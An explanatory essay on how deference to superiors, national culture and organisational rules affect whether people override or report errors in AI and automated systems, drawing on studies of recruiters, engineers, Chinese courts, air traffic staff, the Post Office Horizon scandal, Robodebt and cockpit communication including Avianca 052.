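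The warning had little apparent effect, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. But participants relied little on either AI, which hardly suggests blind obedience. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though they would have earned more by always following either AI.

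The evidence about employers comes from later interviews and workshops with thirteen of the participants who volunteered. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

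This suggests that an overseer may let a discriminatory recommendation pass because she thinks her employer would approve of it. The same loyalty would lead her to override an AI that was losing the company money. This loyalty need not come from fear, since a recruiter may sincerely believe that the company has the right to decide what it looks for in applicants. Thirteen volunteers are too few for a comparison between Germany (power distance score 35) and Italy (50).

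#### Engineers in a Chinese petrochemical firm

*An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier survey that asked directly about bosses. It questioned 180 engineers at a large company in eastern China in April and May 2020. The company had just introduced an AI system that listened for signs of failure in machinery and raised an alarm. The engineers then inspected the equipment and decided whether it needed repair, so they were overseeing AI in the full sense.

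Engineers trusted the system more if they believed top management was committed to AI, if their leader was authoritarian, and if they trusted the people promoting the system inside the company. Li and colleagues measured authoritarian leadership with questions such as whether the leader demanded complete obedience and punished those who broke his rules. They argue that when an AI project is approved, subordinates infer that their leader favours AI and adopt the same view to avoid criticism.

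Authoritarian leadership was the weakest of the three influences. Its correlation with trust in the AI was 0.22, so on its own it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust between engineers, compared with about 41% for trust in the promoters (a correlation of 0.64). The questions about promoters concerned their expertise, effort and good intentions, not their rank. Engineers seem to have trusted the AI mainly because they trusted the people who vouched for it, not because they were afraid to contradict them.

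The survey also can't show that the engineers were following their leaders' opinion of AI, because it didn't measure that opinion. If they were, engineers under an authoritarian leader who thought the system was useless should have distrusted it. The company's technical management department helped run the survey, so engineers with strict bosses may have thought it wise to report trust they didn't feel. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that subordinates may express trust in AI, whatever they think of it, when their leader punishes disobedience.

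They nevertheless advise managers that groups with an authoritarian culture have an advantage in using AI. Such a culture would be an advantage if the only obstacle were reluctance to use a good system, but a disadvantage if the AI missed a failing pump and an engineer who had noticed the vibration kept quiet. The survey measured trust in the first weeks of a system's use and recorded no decisions about alarms.

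### Rules that back the machine and rules that back the overseer

An organisation's rules can make deference more or less likely. A rule backs the machine if an overseer can accept its output without effort but needs a reason, or somebody's permission, to reject it. Accepting is then the safe choice, even for a person with no special respect for authority. A rule backs the overseer if she can reject the output on her own judgement without harming her career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles for oversight that overseers should know they may override the output, and that doing so should not harm their careers where managers measure how many cases staff get through.

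There are good reasons to ask for an explanation of an override. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Having to write down a reason might stop a judge from acting on a prejudice. But if only overrides need a reason, a tired overseer who is unsure will follow the machine to save herself work, whether or not it is right.

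#### Must Chinese judges explain themselves to the AI?

In July 2022, news outlets around the world reported that China had a strict rule of this kind, requiring judges to consult an AI system in every case and to explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The story came from an article by court officials, which Chen covered for the South China Morning Post in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. Chen wrote that the system had a role in every verdict, suggesting laws and earlier cases, drafting documents and changing perceived human errors in the verdict.

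The officials' article, Xu, Sun and colleagues' *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (2022), is largely about the engineering needed to connect tens of thousands of separate computer systems, which courts at different levels had paid for and built themselves. Because the systems were separate, one court's software could require written explanations while another's did not.

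Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022) backs the human overseer. It contradicts the idea that judges have a general duty to follow AI's results or justify departing from them. AI must never decide in place of a judge, its results are for reference only, and every user may decline to use it or stop using it. The judge remains responsible for the decision.

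Under Article 10, by contrast, courts should support AI that warns of departures from the usual standards of judgment, as part of court management. The opinion does not require judges to answer these warnings in writing, but it allows local courts to require it. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China AI Justice Atlas* notes that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings, so the opinion is also guidance.

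*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe systems in some Chinese courts that warn when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or official guidelines. A judge who wants to go ahead must first justify the difference to the court's leaders. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province described their software, which drafts whole judgments, as "multiple-choice justice".

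So the widely repeated claim is wrong as a statement of the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion but close to what Luo found in practice. An important difference is that, in Luo's account, the judge departs from past cases that an algorithm has selected, and answers to senior colleagues for it. The leaders use the software to see which rulings to examine, so even a judge with no respect for computers would still have a reason to conform. Luo does not say how many courts work this way or how often leaders reject a judge's explanation.

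Since then, statements by senior officials have combined both kinds of rule. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The same work report promoted closer supervision by senior court leaders and a single platform for following each case from start to finish, according to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). Sole responsibility gives a judge a strong reason to check the AI, but if leaders can see every departure from the usual result, she also has a reason to leave the AI's result unchanged.

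*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a newer guide to AI agents in court work, restricts the machine further. Meng and Liu wrote it for a joint group that included the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, and they warn that judges may hand over too much because it is convenient. The guide therefore forbids AI agents from offering a recommended ruling or a conclusion at one click, and requires a person to confirm every key decision. A judge who never sees a recommended ruling can't defer to it. The guide does not address judges who fear their own court's leaders.

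Deference is difficult to recognise in court statistics. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied "206", a system in Shanghai that suggests sentences to prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with the AI's support and 65.6% of those recommended without it. Deference to a state-backed system may explain the gap, but so may two other things. The AI learned from past verdicts, so it should be good at predicting what judges would have decided anyway, and prosecutors may also have used it in simpler cases. Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives better evidence of deference among the prosecutors, who found it very hard to depart from a suggested sentence once it was on the screen.

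None of this shows that Chinese culture makes judges defer. A Danish judge who had to defend each unusual ruling to the president of her court might also conform. Official backing doesn't guarantee lasting obedience either. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts, Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier habits.

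#### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between those who build a high-risk system and those who use it. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

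These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The Act states this duty in general terms and gives much less detail than the EU's AI Act on what the supervisor must be able to do. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

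Neither law mentions deference to superiors, nor do the Chinese texts. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the fear of contradicting the manager who bought the system. The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 come closest. A regulator could read them to mean that a hospital must not punish a nurse for overriding its triage tool. But a hospital could also claim to comply by writing in her job description that she may override the tool, even if her supervisor questions every override.

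The EU also applies the same two articles in Austria and France, which are far apart on Hofstede's index. If deference to superiors weakens oversight, the same formal authority may be less useful to an overseer in one country than in another.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Low power distance does not guarantee that an institution will listen. Britain scores 35 on Hofstede's index, five points below the United States, yet its Post Office defended a faulty computer system for about 20 years. The system, Horizon, was accounting software from Fujitsu, not AI, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon could make cash appear to be missing from a branch when nobody had taken any.

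Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. They did some of an overseer's work with almost none of the powers. They could see that a figure was wrong but not what fault had caused it, and they couldn't record a dispute on the Horizon screen. They had to phone a helpline, where staff told many of them that nobody else was having such trouble.

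Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, in the north of England, phoned 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won. The court also ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. This rule favored the machine, and it was especially hard on the subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown the faults.

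In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a High Court case against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. The following year, the head of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior Post Office staff had known, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

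Many subpostmasters, including Castleton, challenged the figures repeatedly, as people in a country with low power distance might be expected to do, so silence doesn't explain what happened. In a more deferential country, fewer might have kept phoning, and the 555 might never have gone to court. But the Post Office could demand the money, end a subpostmaster's contract and prosecute, and it treated a disputed shortfall as a sign of theft or incompetence.

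## Do people report AI errors to those above them?

The subpostmasters could only report Horizon's errors, because they had no power to correct its figures. A triage nurse can both report her AI tool's errors and override it, but overriding it helps only one patient. To get the fault fixed for everyone, she has to report that the tool gives too low a priority to grey, sweating patients with normal readings.

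Suppose 300 such patients a year arrive at the hospitals that use the tool. Nurses spot the mistake in 240 cases and override it without telling anybody. The other 60 patients wait too long, and about 60 more will next year. The unreported overrides may hide the fault, because 240 patients get the right care and the tool seems to be working. The software may log each override, but an entry showing a change from Level III to Level II does not record what the nurse saw.

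Reporting an AI error is also socially riskier than overriding it. The report usually goes to someone with more power, who may have chosen or defended the tool. It may also draw attention to a nurse's own record if she accepted the same wrong recommendation last week. Norms about authority should therefore affect reports more than overrides.

### Why people keep quiet

The nurse may fear that her supervisor will blame her or consider her a troublemaker. She may think reporting is pointless because management won't act on it. Or she may feel that choosing and judging equipment is her superiors' job, and that it would be disrespectful to embarrass them.

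Power distance should strengthen the last of these most directly, since it means accepting that some people decide and others don't. It should also make reporting seem more futile, because a nurse who expects managers to ignore junior staff has little reason to report an error. Its effect on fear is less clear. Fear of disagreeing with managers is part of Hofstede's measure of power distance, but someone comfortable with hierarchy may trust her superiors and not fear them.

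*International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 8,222 employees in 33 countries about relations between people at work, not AI. Participants thought of situations in which a colleague or supervisor had done something wrong or inefficient, then rated how often they had stayed silent out of fear, out of resignation, to protect others, or for selfish reasons such as avoiding extra work. The researchers compared the answers with power distance scores from GLOBE, an international research programme on leadership and culture, which were available for 21 of their 35 samples.

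Employees in countries with higher power distance more often kept quiet out of resignation and to protect others. Keeping quiet out of fear was not significantly related to power distance. When Knoll and colleagues analysed power distance together with two other cultural dimensions, only its link with silence out of resignation remained significant.

These results are tentative. The study tested 36 relationships between nine cultural dimensions and four motives, and found four significant ones. Chance alone would produce about two. The links with resignation and protecting others deserve more weight than the rest because the researchers had predicted them.

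The ranking of countries also contradicts some stereotypes. People in China reported some of the least silence, and people in Canada some of the most. Knoll and colleagues suggest that people may remember keeping quiet more readily when they think they should have spoken up. If so, a Canadian nurse might report more silence than a Chinese nurse who had spoken up no more often.

By contrast, *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* (Dai, 2022) found that fear of authority explained why people who believed more strongly in hierarchy communicated less well with superiors. Their communication with colleagues and subordinates was largely unaffected. The paper's four studies included 1,063 participants, and the result held in both China and the United States.

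Both findings could be right, because Dai compared individuals and Knoll and colleagues compared countries. Within one hospital, the nurses who believe most in hierarchy may be the most afraid of the head of department, even if nurses in hierarchical countries are no more afraid on average. The difference in measures also matters, because Hofstede asked directly about fear when measuring power distance and GLOBE did not.

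### Air traffic staff at 21 national providers

Air traffic control depends on staff reporting small problems before they cause a collision. *Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020) analysed a survey of 13,573 controllers, engineers, administrators and managers at 21 national providers of air traffic services. The survey measured how staff perceived their organisation's safety culture, meaning its shared norms and practices around safety.

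Tear and colleagues found support for all three of their hypotheses: that managers would see the safety culture more favourably than frontline staff, that staff in countries with higher power distance would see it less favourably, and that higher power distance would widen the gap between managers and staff.

*Divergent perceptions of safety culture between occupational groups* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2016), an earlier conference paper, found that higher national power distance was associated with lower safety culture scores among managers, controllers and administrators, but not among engineers and technical staff. This may be because engineers mostly report equipment faults, which embarrass nobody in particular, while a controller's report may concern a colleague's mistake. If so, people might report an AI system's errors fairly freely as long as no superior has staked their reputation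 on the system.

#### How large the differences were

Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans Frontières*, give detailed figures from the same survey programme, for 17 European countries between 2011 and 2013. Three of the questions concerned reporting. They asked whether the organisation treated people who reported incidents fairly, whether it encouraged them to voice concerns, and whether they got timely feedback. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is most favourable, were:

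| | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern Europe** | 4.08 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| **Western Europe** | 3.23 | 3.42 | 0.19 |
| **Eastern Europe** | 3.00 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| **Southern Europe** | 2.26 | 3.55 | 1.29 |

In Southern Europe, the managers thought reporting worked reasonably well, but their staff thought it worked badly. This gap could be dangerous with AI, because a manager who believes that staff feel free to report, and who receives few reports, may conclude that the system makes few errors.

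Operational staff in Southern Europe averaged 3.87 on questions about their colleagues' commitment to safety, almost the same as staff in Western and Eastern Europe. They had much less confidence in the reporting system, so a general habit of answering negatively doesn't explain their low scores on reporting.

Power distance only partly fits the table. It is highest in Eastern Europe by the national scores that Reader and colleagues used, yet Southern Europe had the worst reporting scores and by far the widest gap. Uncertainty avoidance fits the order of the regions better. It is lowest in the north, then rises through the west and east to the south. People who are uncomfortable with unclear situations may dislike sending a report when they can't predict how their employer will react.

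Views of reporting were also less favourable in countries with higher power distance (correlation −0.28) and higher uncertainty avoidance (−0.40). Taken separately, power distance accounts for about 8% of the variation between respondents and uncertainty avoidance for about 16%. *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) likewise found less favourable views where uncertainty avoidance was higher, among 13,616 staff in 21 countries. It used data from the same survey programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

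The correlations are also less reliable than they seem from the sample size. Reader and colleagues used data from 6,407 people, but everyone in a country has the same cultural score, so the comparison is effectively between 17 countries. One provider supplied 1,258 of the 1,916 operational staff from Southern Europe, and its management may have influenced the region's low score more than anything Southern Europeans have in common.

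The survey measured what people thought of reporting, not how many reports they made. Reader and colleagues kept the countries anonymous partly because a bad score could lead a provider to hide its problems or encourage staff to answer more favourably next time.

### Meetings help less when staff think the boss isn't interested

Employers often try to overcome silence by inviting staff to meetings. *Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005) examined whether this works equally well everywhere. It used a 1997 survey of 136,018 employees in 421 units of one multinational company, across 24 countries.

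Huang and colleagues counted how often employees chose "No Opinion" on 21 questions, including several about the quality of their managers. Employees in countries with higher power distance chose it slightly more often. Adding power distance to the statistical model explained only about 2% more of the variation between units, and the improvement was not significant at the usual 5% level.

The relationship is loose in the raw averages. Malaysian employees chose "No Opinion" 17% of the time and Austrians 10%, as the theory predicts, but Turkish employees chose it only 7% of the time and Americans 15%. Across the 24 countries, the correlation with power distance is about 0.32, below the roughly 0.40 needed for statistical significance.

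The more useful result concerns what reduced the silence. Huang and colleagues measured how far each unit involved its staff in formal activities such as quality meetings. They also measured whether staff thought they could challenge established ways of working and talk openly to superiors without reprisals. The table gives the change in "No Opinion" answers, in standardised units, that went with more formal involvement:

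| | Staff think bosses are closed to criticism | Staff think bosses are open to criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Low power distance** | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| **High power distance** | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

In low power distance countries, formal involvement was associated with less silence among staff, whatever they thought of their bosses. In high power distance countries, this was true only where staff also believed their bosses wanted to hear from them. A monthly meeting about AI errors might therefore produce useful reports at a Danish hospital even if managers seem unenthusiastic, but few at a Malaysian hospital unless managers visibly welcome criticism.

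However, "No Opinion" is a crude measure of silence. The questionnaire was anonymous, so employees had little to fear from answering, and some may have had no view on their company's new products. The survey also does not show that the meetings caused people to speak, since units whose staff already spoke freely may have held more of them.

Individual attitudes may predict speaking up better than nationality. In 2009, Isabel Botero and Linn Van Dyne studied employees in the United States and Colombia. In both countries, employees who were more accepting of hierarchy spoke up less, and those who got on better with their boss spoke up more. Knoll and colleagues object that research of this kind can't support general claims about national differences because it covers too few countries, often ones chosen as typical examples of a culture.

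Hospital staff can also find reporting difficult in a country with little deference. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture* surveyed operating theatre staff at six hospitals in Norway, whose pilots were among the least willing to accept an autocratic captain. Teamwork was the only strength it found, while the weaknesses included reporting safety events, learning from them and support from hospital management. Many staff answered "I don't know" to the questions about reporting, which suggests that people without leadership roles often couldn't see how the process worked.

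### Reporting when the error is an AI's

Staff who work with AI may need psychological safety before they will report its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues asked the Shanghai triage nurses about this. In a newer survey, *Governing algorithms, empowering people*, Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda (2026) questioned 290 employees in India whose organisations used AI to help manage staff, for example by rating performance or recommending promotions.

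Employees who better understood how the AI reached its decisions felt safer asking questions and raising concerns, and those who felt safer also reported more control over their own work. Patnaik and colleagues argue that an employee who knows which data and criteria an AI used can point to a specific mistake. Without that knowledge, she can only say that the result seems wrong, and her manager may think she just dislikes new technology. They add that a formal appeal procedure may help little if employees are afraid to use it.

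This applies to the nurse as well. A supervisor can easily dismiss a report that the tool "seems unreliable", but if the nurse says that it ignores skin colour and sweating, the developer has something to check.

However, Patnaik and colleagues measured employees' sense of autonomy and, like Jiang and colleagues, did not count reports of AI errors. Each survey covered a single country, so comparing them can't show whether culture affects reporting. The AI was also judging the Indian employees themselves, so they had a personal reason to complain, which overseers usually lack.

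#### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The law can require an organisation to report even if it would rather not. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the national authorities about a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to inform the provider and the authorities immediately if it identifies such an incident. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

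These duties fall on organisations, which often learn of an incident only if an employee tells them. They also apply only after serious harm. If the nurse overrides the tool in time, the patient is unhurt and there is no serious incident to report, even though the same fault may later kill someone. The authorities would probably never learn of the 240 silent overrides in the earlier example.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. This may reassure an employee who is afraid of dismissal. It offers less to an employee who thinks nobody will act, or who doesn't want to embarrass her head of department, and those were the motives that Knoll and colleagues linked to power distance. The protection also may not cover someone who reports an AI system's wrong recommendation, because a wrong recommendation is not necessarily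 a breach of the Act.

### Robodebt

Australia scores slightly lower than the United States on Hofstede's power distance index. Between 2015 and 2019, its government pursued more than 400,000 people for welfare debts under an automated scheme known as Robodebt, which used simple rules rather than AI. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, published a detailed account of what happened to warnings from inside the government.

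Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only annual figures, so the software often divided a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having earned that much in every fortnight she was out of work, and calculate that she owed money. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies by hand, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person accused had to find evidence that the software was wrong.

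Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave the first warnings in late 2014, before the scheme began, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem. Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because her minister, Scott Morrison, wanted to pursue it and the promised savings depended on averaging. Campbell had told the inquiry that the omission was an oversight.

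Frontline staff saw the effects. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote directly to Campbell to explain how the scheme was claiming money that people did not owe. She reported the problem as an overseer should, since she knew the work, described the fault and wrote to the person with the power to act. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging had no proper legal basis, and the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

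Low power distance may have helped Taylor write to the head of a department with tens of thousands of employees, but it did not make her superiors act on what she wrote. Similarly, in cockpit transcripts, power distance had almost no relationship with how well crews listened to juniors.

On Holmes's account, people much higher up also deferred to their superiors. Campbell outranked nearly everyone in her department, but her minister wanted the scheme. A report about an AI system may likewise pass through several managers, any of whom can stop it to please a superior. Surveys of frontline staff would not detect this, because the nurse or compliance officer has already spoken up.

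## How does politeness weaken a warning?

Colleen Taylor described Robodebt's fault plainly when she reported it, but many people who speak up soften their warnings or requests to avoid giving offence, which linguists call mitigated speech. A nurse may tell her head of department that the triage tool has been "a little relaxed about stomach pain" when she means that it is leaving heart attack patients in the waiting room. Her head of department may not realise that anyone is in danger.

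### The weight of a correction

The best-known explanation of why people soften what they say is politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and expanded into a book in 1987. In their theory, face consists of the wish for other people's approval and the wish to act without interference. A correction threatens both, because it implies that the hearer was wrong and presses them to do something about it.

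Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how serious such a threat is by adding three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their culture considers the act to be. With invented scores from 0 to 5 for each, the nurse's choices might look like this:

| | D | P | R | W |
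|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She tells a nurse she has worked with for years that the tool got a patient wrong** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **She tells the head of department who bought the tool that it has a dangerous fault** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **She does the same in a more deferential hospital** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| **She overrides the tool on the screen and tells nobody** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As W rises, speakers go from saying the thing outright to saying it in a friendly way ("we're all in this together"), saying it apologetically, hinting at it, and finally keeping quiet. The theory therefore predicts that people will hint most to powerful people they don't know well, about matters that would embarrass them. Power distance affects P, since the same head of department has more power over staff in some workplaces than in others.

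Brown and Levinson made an exception for emergencies, when people shout "Watch out!" at a stranger or a boss without softening it. But the exception only helps if the speaker is sure there is an emergency. The formula also calls for a softer warning when the mistake is worse, because a worse mistake is more embarrassing and so raises R. That is also when the hearer most needs to understand the warning.

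### Six ways to ask for a different triage level

*Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) sorts pilots' requests into six classes, from most to least direct. Gladwell later popularized a version of this ranking in *Outliers*. The ranking applies equally well in a hospital. Suppose the tool has put the grey, sweating man at Level III, and the nurse needs a doctor's approval to move him to Level II.

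| | What the nurse says | What the doctor does not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Command** | "Change him to Level II." | Why |
| **Obligation** | "We need to move him up to Level II." | Why, or who should do it |
| **Suggestion** | "Let's move him up to Level II." | Why, or that the change is necessary |
| **Query** | "Which level would you like to move him to?" | Why, or which level she thinks is right |
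| **Preference** | "I think it would be wise to move him up." | Why, how far, or whether she would insist |
| **Hint** | "He looks rather grey for a Level III." | That she wants anything changed |

The pressure on the doctor decreases from top to bottom, but the amount of information doesn't decrease as steadily. Only the hint mentions the man's colour, which is the reason for the change. A command without a reason gives the doctor nothing to check. The most informative version combines two of them: "We need to move him up to Level II. He's grey and sweating." Even that doesn't mention the tool, so it may save this patient without anybody learning that the AI made a mistake.

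Hints are attractive because they are easy to take back. If the nurse only remarks on the patient's colour and the doctor answers "He's fine", she hasn't lost an argument. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* describes two ways a hint can fail. The hearer may take it literally and miss the request, or may notice the request but mistake the speaker's politeness for doubt.

One example is an Air Florida flight that took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982 with ice on the aircraft and a false reading of engine power. The first officer remarked several times on the ice while they waited, and the captain did nothing. During the take-off run, the first officer said that the engine reading didn't seem right. The captain told him it was. The first officer objected once more, then added, "Ah, maybe it is." The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing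 78 people. Both pilots worked for an American airline, so such hinting isn't confined to countries with high power distance.

#### Do softer suggestions fail more often?

In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) tested this on the transcripts of eight accidents, including Air Florida and United 173. They rated remarks on a four-step scale: aggravated (such as a remark with a swear word in it), direct ("Close the window"), slightly softened ("Would you close the window?") and highly softened ("Please, would you mind closing the window?"). Six airline professionals who rated a sample agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

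Crew members softened requests to superiors more than requests to subordinates, and everyone softened less once the whole crew had recognised a problem or an emergency. Both results fit Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. Suggestions that captains did not adopt were softer on average than those they adopted. New topics that nobody else took up were also raised more softly, on average, than those that others took up.

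About 25 minutes before United 173 crashed, the captain wanted to allow another 15 minutes before landing. The flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." Somebody answered "Right", and the aircraft kept circling. The flight engineer had stated the problem accurately but hadn't asked the captain to do anything about it.

The result about suggestions is based on only 62 of them, and their soft wording may not be why they failed. A first officer who is unsure whether there is a problem will probably speak more softly, and will also be wrong more often, so a captain might sensibly reject more of his suggestions. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of uncertainty, researchers would need to give the same correct warning in several wordings to captains who don't know about the danger.

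### How captains and first officers word a correction

Fischer and Orasanu varied the situation in controlled experiments, though on paper. They gave 157 American pilots, all men, eight short descriptions of a colleague's error and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, the other pilot is flying towards thunderstorms shown on the weather radar. Captains read that a first officer had made the error, and first officers read that a captain had.

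Captains mostly wrote commands ("Turn 30° right"), while first officers mostly wrote hints ("That return at 25 miles looks mean"). Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, and hints about a third as often. In a separate comparison with female pilots, wording again differed by rank but not by sex.

Captains and first officers were both more direct when the danger was greater. Commands made up 47% of captains' requests in low-risk situations and 63% in high-risk ones. Among first officers, the combined share of commands, obligation statements and suggestions rose from 24% to 47%. But hints remained first officers' most common type of request, even when the aircraft was at risk.

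The formula's uncomfortable implication was only partly correct. Pilots were not generally less direct when the mistake was more embarrassing. When risk was low, American first officers were more direct about a captain's serious errors than about his oversights. When risk was high, however, they hinted more often when the mistake was more embarrassing. This exception is worrying because a dangerous error that would humiliate a superior is the kind that most needs a plain warning.

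#### Europe and the United States

Fischer and Orasanu repeated the experiment with 376 pilots from three unnamed European countries. Surveys of pilots' attitudes had found a steeper hierarchy in European cockpits than in American ones, so the researchers expected European first officers to hint more. Instead, European first officers wrote more commands than their American counterparts, and European captains wrote more hints. In one of the countries, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

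Fischer and Orasanu suggest that the surveys measured whether pilots think crew members should question the captain, while the experiment measured how pilots would do it once they had to. If that is right, a questionnaire about power distance may predict whether a nurse reports an AI's error better than it predicts how plainly she words the report.

The experiment recorded only what pilots said they would say first. A first officer whose hint gets no answer might then give a command, as Ahluwalia went from asking a question to repeatedly calling for a go-around at Mangalore.

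#### Which wordings pilots thought would work

In a final study, 63 American pilots imagined that they had made the errors themselves and rated how well each wording would get them to act. Captains rated obligation statements ("we need to"), preferences and hints from a first officer above commands. First officers also preferred obligation statements to commands from a captain. Pilots rated obligation statements above commands even when the risk was high. Yet in the first study, captains had used obligation statements for only 4% of their requests.

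Adding a reason to a request raised its ratings without making it seem less direct. But pilots tended to give reasons where they were needed least. In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer found that first officers gave a reason with 83% of their commands but only about 30% of their indirect requests.

The good ratings for hints seem to contradict what Goguen and colleagues found in real cockpits. Some of the hints were hard to misunderstand, such as "Clearance was to 9000!" to a pilot at the wrong altitude. The test was also flawed because the pilots had just read a description of their own mistake, so they knew what every hint referred to. A captain who hasn't noticed the storm, or a doctor who hasn't looked at the patient, doesn't have that help. The researchers who ran the test also defined an effective wording as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew,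 which put commands at a disadvantage.

The result is more reliable for comparing obligation statements with commands. Both name the action, so knowing about the error beforehand gives neither much of an advantage. A nurse who says "we need to" avoids giving a doctor an order and still conveys nearly the same information.

### Avianca 052

On the evening of 25 January 1990, Avianca 052 was flying from Medellín, Colombia, to New York's Kennedy airport with 158 people on board. Bad weather had caused long delays, and controllers made the aircraft circle in three places for 77 minutes in total. The NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) reconstructs what the crew said and what the controllers understood.

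At 8.44 pm a controller told the crew to expect a further wait until 9.05. The first officer, who handled the radio, replied, "I think we need priority." He said they could wait about five more minutes. When the controller asked about their alternate airport, he said they no longer had the fuel to reach Boston. A second controller, who was arranging the next stage of the flight, did not hear the part about Boston. He told his colleagues only that the aircraft could wait five minutes. They accepted the aircraft at once, but then treated it like any other arrival and even sent it round in a full circle to make space.

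The crew took the clearance to mean the controllers had understood. "They are giving us priority," one of them said in Spanish at 9.09. The controllers thought they had dealt with the request by letting the aircraft leave the holding pattern.

At 9.23 the crew failed to see the runway and abandoned the landing. The captain told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency. The first officer acknowledged a change of heading and added that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". The captain repeated the instruction and asked whether he had done it. "Yes sir, I already advised him," the first officer said. A controller then proposed taking them about 15 miles north-east before turning back, and asked if that was fine with their fuel. The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." Six minutes later the engines began to fail. He reported that they had lost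 two and asked for "priority please". The aircraft crashed on Long Island, and 73 people died.

The first officer never said "emergency" on the radio. "We're running out of fuel" is a hint on Fischer and Orasanu's ladder because it states a problem without making a request. Gladwell blamed Colombian deference, and so do many later accounts. Wikipedia's *Intercultural and Plane Crashes*, for example, suggests that a culture of high power distance may have made the crew reluctant to ask for help.

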